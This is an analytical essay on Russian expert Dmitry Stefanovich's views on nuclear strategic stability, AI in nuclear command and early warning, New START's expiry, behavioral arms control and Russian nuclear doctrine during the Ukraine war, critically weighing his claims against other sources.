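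Stefanovich would have a better case if he called the pledges inadequate. Some Western experts do, and say that without benchmarks the pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A government can promise that a person will always decide and still end up with officers who approve whatever appears on the screen, as he feared in 2019. His footnote on Lavender hints at this problem, but he doesn't develop the point.

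His complaint about sensitivity is hard to reconcile with his own proposal. A pledge to keep humans in charge reveals almost nothing about how a country's forces work, though an account of how officers use software in early warning could reveal a lot. Russia had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces when Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025. In the separate UN debate on autonomous weapons, it had rejected any notion of "meaningful" control as inappropriate. If humans are always in the chain, as Stefanovich says, Moscow would give up little by promising to keep them there. A sceptic in Moscow could reply that nobody can verify such a promise, and that Russia would lose the deterrent value of leaving Perimeter's role uncertain.

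In November 2026, after his article was published, China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree on an agenda for AI in the nuclear field before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to RT (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that the three presidents made a statement at the summit that was much more general than a pledge about AI, agreeing on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won.

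### Language models and recent remarks

Stefanovich also writes in his 2025 article that wide civilian use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, leads to a better understanding of AI's limitations, which may help the armed forces too. He made these remarks before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are of little use for judging what current models can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, supports his more general idea. It suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it.

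Experience could also make people too trusting. Someone who has seen a program give good answers every day for a year has less reason to question it when it is wrong, and office work does not show how it would behave in a nuclear crisis. Stefanovich does not connect his hope about familiarity with his earlier fear of dependence.

In his most recent known comments on AI, he told the state news agency RIA Novosti on 23 September 2026 that it could make weapons of mass destruction easier to create. According to a fuller account from Sputnik's Chinese service, he cited reports by the American AI company Anthropic in which non-state groups and sometimes state bodies used AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones. Those examples show that people seek such help, but missiles and drones are not in themselves weapons of mass destruction. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is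 still obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which software cannot supply.

Sputnik reported his comments alongside news that an Anthropic researcher had quit over fears of catastrophe and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing the development of more powerful models. In the quoted remarks, Stefanovich did not express those fears or support a slowdown. He does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether he thinks people could lose control of advanced general-purpose AI. His 2019 warning about drones getting out of control was about a particular underwater weapon.

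## How does he think nuclear risks can be reduced?

Stefanovich wants to remove the reasons a government might have to fire nuclear weapons first. In "Stable Strategicness", his September 2026 article for Russia in Global Affairs, he compares this narrow idea of strategic stability with two broader ones that China helped to shape. Russia and China use the term "global strategic stability" in their joint statements, and it includes non-proliferation and arms control. China has also offered the United States "constructive strategic stability", a framework for peaceful coexistence between the two superpowers. As far as he can tell, the current American government has no interest in discussing either idea.

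In *Nuclear Weapons*, a PIR Center yearbook chapter from autumn 2025, he adds that an incentive to strike first would arise only after several technical and operational steps, and very probably only during a war. The chapter is attributed to him here because its author cites Stefanovich's previous chapter as his own. The narrow definition doesn't cover fighting below the nuclear level, as he admitted in 2025, so the chapter adds a second aim, to prevent any direct war between nuclear powers.

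The 2026 article also argues that lasting coexistence requires legally binding limits on what states may do and with which weapons, and that learning an opponent's "real red lines" and staying behind them is not enough. His earlier work helps explain why. Nuclear powers deliberately keep their conditions for nuclear use vague, and he warned in 2022 that events might meet those conditions unexpectedly.

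The war in Ukraine has shown that red lines can be a poor guide to how a state will respond. Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. Ukrainian drones have since hit heavy bombers and early-warning radars, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Stefanovich concludes that escalation is not automatic. An opponent could draw the more dangerous conclusion that Russia will not enforce its other red lines either.

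Binding limits also have a weakness, because governments abandon them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023. In *The view from Moscow*, Stefanovich (2026) calls the US withdrawal the most dramatic of the bad decisions behind today's troubles, but he does not mention the Russian suspension.

### After New START

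New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the Americans gave no formal answer. Stefanovich told Subbotin (2026), in *The world will not collapse on February 5*, that "catastrophe" was too strong a word. He expected no sudden jump in numbers, but thought both arsenals could grow significantly within three to five years. CFR, an American think tank, noted reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, though both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

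He says a five-power version of New START "will never happen". Inspections are one obstacle. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 a year, or 36 in all. If each of five states could inspect each of the others as often, the total would be 360. Limits on warheads are a harder problem. Equal ceilings would let China, Britain and France build up to about 1,500 warheads each, which Washington and Moscow would not accept. Unequal ceilings would require those three to formally give up any claim to equality.

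He prefers what Russian officials call the "security equation", a set of separate arrangements, some binding and some not, some between two states and some among several. Together they would cover every weapon that could help in a first strike or weaken the retaliation, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. His January 2021 essay in Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich (2021), *Security Index Occasional Paper Series № 3 (18), 2021*, already dealt with extending arms control to shorter-range nuclear weapons, conventional precision missiles, missile defence and space.

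In February 2026 he told a panel recorded for the Stimson Center's *Trialogue Live* about the fear behind this approach. It expands on the worry about missile defence in his Academy essay by adding allied conventional missiles and tactical nuclear weapons to the American strategic forces in the first strike. He calls this a "boogeyman scenario" and once thought it far off, but he now finds Americans who want to build such a system.

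The equation includes much of what the narrow definition excluded, since almost any modern weapon could play some part in that scenario. It also gives every government a reason to delay agreement on one item until it gets what it wants on another. Stefanovich partly concedes this when he complains that all sides pick the subjects that suit them. Eventually he wants new binding limits on warheads and delivery vehicles, which is a more conventional goal. The "warhead" could be a unit of accounting, as it was under New START, which counted each heavy bomber as one warhead whatever it carried.

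### Technologies that cut both ways

In a 2025 article, Stefanovich sorts disruptive technologies into three groups. *Support* technologies, such as supercomputers, quantum technologies and satellites, help armed forces plan, watch and maintain their weapons. *Combat* technologies, such as scramjets and other new engines, go into the weapons themselves. *Universal* technologies serve many purposes and include machine learning for large data sets, AI in logistics, heat-resistant materials and new propellants.

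The grouping describes what a technology is for, not how dangerous it is. Stefanovich thinks no technology is stabilising or destabilising in itself, because the effect depends on how a state uses it and how its rivals respond. States can use supercomputers to keep old warheads reliable without test explosions, but also to plan attacks in finer detail. The yearbook chapter applies the same reasoning to AI, which could make early warning more reliable but also help interceptors pick out decoys.

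He is right that the same tool can have both effects, but that does not make them equally likely. According to the chapter, the harmful effects are likely to prevail if the great powers do not talk to each other. Asking which uses threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate would separate the cases better than his three groups do.

### Promises without inspectors

The 2025 article proposes modest first steps. Each government could declare which uses of a new technology it considers acceptable and which would always bring rapid escalation. Stefanovich's examples are Russia's pledge not to be the first to put weapons in space and the American initiative on responsible military AI. Unofficial experts could agree on glossaries, as the UN's disarmament research institute did for space security, although he grants that a glossary can itself become a problem. Researchers should also study other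 countries' fears in good faith and not dismiss them as invented.

Declarations alone probably don't restrain anyone. One test came after the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. The treaty had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and Russia proposed a moratorium on deploying them. According to the yearbook chapter, the initiative failed, but in May 2026 Stefanovich wrote that it had helped to slow and shrink deployments on both sides. Russia's deployments may also have been slow because, as he told Gady in 2019, it had limited money, factories and trained staff for such missiles. Russia fired one, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, more than eight months before its foreign ministry renounced the moratorium.

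His second piece of evidence is that in spring 2026 neither Russia nor the United States seemed to be deploying warheads beyond the New START limits. But he estimates that a large build-up takes three to five years, so the absence of one after a few months doesn't show that either country is holding back.

Nuclear testing supports his argument better. None of the five recognised nuclear powers had openly exploded a nuclear device between 1996 and the time he wrote, even though the treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. A worldwide network monitors for explosions, and he expects that if one country tested, others would follow. Each government therefore knows that its rivals would notice a test and respond with their own.

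Putin's offer on New START meets that standard less well. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, who favoured accepting it, told the Stimson panel that it included no verification or exchange of data. He said American intelligence can count Russian launchers very well, but without inspections it will grow less sure how many warheads they carry. Stefanovich told Subbotin that nobody can control software by treaty, and he would settle for exchanges of information about each side's concerns.

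His most practical proposals limit what states do rather than what they own, an approach he calls "behavioral arms control". The five powers could write down their existing patrol practices for submarines that carry nuclear missiles and notify one another before test launches from them. If a country then sent out more submarines than the agreed norm, the others would read it as a signal. Satellites can often show which submarines have left port, so the others could partly check whether a country was keeping to the norm. But a navy that changed its schedule because of repairs might send the same signal by accident.

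### What he says about Russian doctrine

Many Western analysts have said that Russia has a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", meaning that it would use a few nuclear weapons early to end a war it was losing. Stefanovich told Gady in 2019 that some Russian military thinkers may have suggested this around the turn of the century, when NATO's conventional advantage was greatest, but that it was never official. He called the scenario "absolutely impossible" now that Russia's conventional forces had improved. Wachs (2022) partly supports him, arguing in *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in Russia's Strategic Deterrence* that official doctrine, military exercises and debates among the Russian elite had so far pointed away from early use.

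He went too far when he added that hardly any Russian who had worked with nuclear weapons would want to use them except after a full-scale nuclear attack. Earlier in the interview he had explained that Russian doctrine also provided for nuclear strikes if a conventional attack threatened the state's existence. He also thought a "signal" strike on an uninhabited area might be closer to reality. He saw such a strike as a way to show that retaliation was inevitable, not as coercion, but a government watching the explosion would have trouble telling which was intended.

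In June 2020 Putin published the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) describes this as the first time Russia had consolidated its policy and made it public. Stefanovich wrote for the Hamburg institute IFSH that the release was perhaps the most surprising thing about the document, and he hoped for more such openness. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Stefanovich, 2020), he added that it should affect how adversaries interpret Russian worries about threats.

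War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* takes a more suspicious view. It remains unclear whether a secret version of the policy exists, and according to Russia's 2017 naval doctrine, showing readiness to use non-strategic nuclear weapons strengthens deterrence as a conflict escalates. The public document is still useful evidence of what Moscow wants others to believe, but it cannot establish what orders Russian commanders have.

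### The war in Ukraine

In a 2022 article for RIAC, Stefanovich described four ways the war could turn nuclear. Russia might use tactical weapons on the battlefield. A clash with NATO might escalate within Europe. A state close to defeat might launch a long-range "signal" strike at a thinly populated area or an isolated military site. The fourth was global nuclear war, which he thought the least likely, and he found the whole subject "overhyped".

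He argued against battlefield use on military grounds, writing that Ukraine had no concentration of troops large enough to justify a nuclear weapon and that a strike would make it harder for Russia's own troops to advance. He also wrote that Russia held the overall initiative, but that soon changed when Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region that September. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* finds that Russian officials adjusted their nuclear signals at key points in the war, and that serious Russian setbacks would probably raise the risk of use. The head of Stefanovich's centre at IMEMO was also more alarmed, writing in RIAC's *The Ukrainian Crisis and Strategic Stability* that the powers were again approaching the line they had almost crossed in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

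Stefanovich also relied on assurances from Russia's leaders that they would use nuclear weapons only if the country's existence was threatened, not over a threat to territory alone. Within two and a half years, Putin weakened that assurance. In November 2024 he revised the Basic Principles to allow nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

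He proposed three precautions in 2022. Moscow and Washington should use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange treaty notifications, to clear up misunderstandings about nuclear signals. The five powers should coordinate again. Governments should bar officials and legislators from saying in public that nuclear strikes are permissible. The ban would take little effort, but it would not have stopped the threat he quotes at the start of his list, of consequences "never seen" in history, because that threat came from Putin.

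### American offers of talks

After NATO's Washington summit in July 2024, Stefanovich called the American wish to discuss arms control with Russia and China "very cynical". He complained that Washington wanted to reduce nuclear risks while keeping its superiority in most other fields, above all in space. At the Stimson panel he said he could not imagine Russia, China or perhaps even France accepting another country's superiority.

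American officials give a different account. New Kontinent's *Experts fear new arms race after New Start treaty expires in 2026* reports that Pranay Vaddi, an official on Joe Biden's National Security Council, said Russia had given no substantive response to American ideas for a successor to New START and had tried to bring other grievances into the talks. Feodor Voitolovsky, the director of IMEMO, acknowledged on the same Stimson panel that Russia had not been ready for the dialogue Biden's officials proposed in 2022 and 2023. The charge of cynicism proves little, because a government can seek military advantage and still sincerely want to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

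Some American critics think such talks are futile whoever proposes them. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Washington, Moscow and Beijing want different things, and that China is building up to gain power at America's expense. Stefanovich would reply that arms control does not need shared ideals. He wants to "re-brand" it as a tool of national security, which lets a country plan its forces with a better idea of what its rivals are doing. This argument works for two states that both fear a costly arms race, but it is less persuasive for China, which, as Voitolovsky told the panel, has no interest in limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

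### Theatre nuclear weapons

Stefanovich returned to limited nuclear war in a radio interview on 3 November 2026. In remarks published by Говорит Москва, he said American officials and experts now talk a great deal about "theatre" nuclear weapons, a newer name for tactical ones. By his account, they reason that if Russia exploded a nuclear weapon in the Baltic region, or China did so in the western Pacific, without striking the United States or allied capitals, Washington would want a limited nuclear response of its own. Supporters believe that having this option strengthens deterrence, he said, but Russia, China and other countries that feel targeted see it as preparation for a limited nuclear war.

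His own view is closer to the second. The yearbook chapter calls the belief that limited nuclear use can restore deterrence the "terminal stage" of a flawed logic. But the American argument closely resembles Russia's 2017 naval doctrine, and Russia has a large stock of non-strategic weapons, which the published remarks leave out. NATO planners could describe those weapons in the words he used about the American ones. The chapter recommends that states explain their deterrent moves and make sure the other side has understood, which would apply to Moscow's theatre weapons as much as to Washington's.
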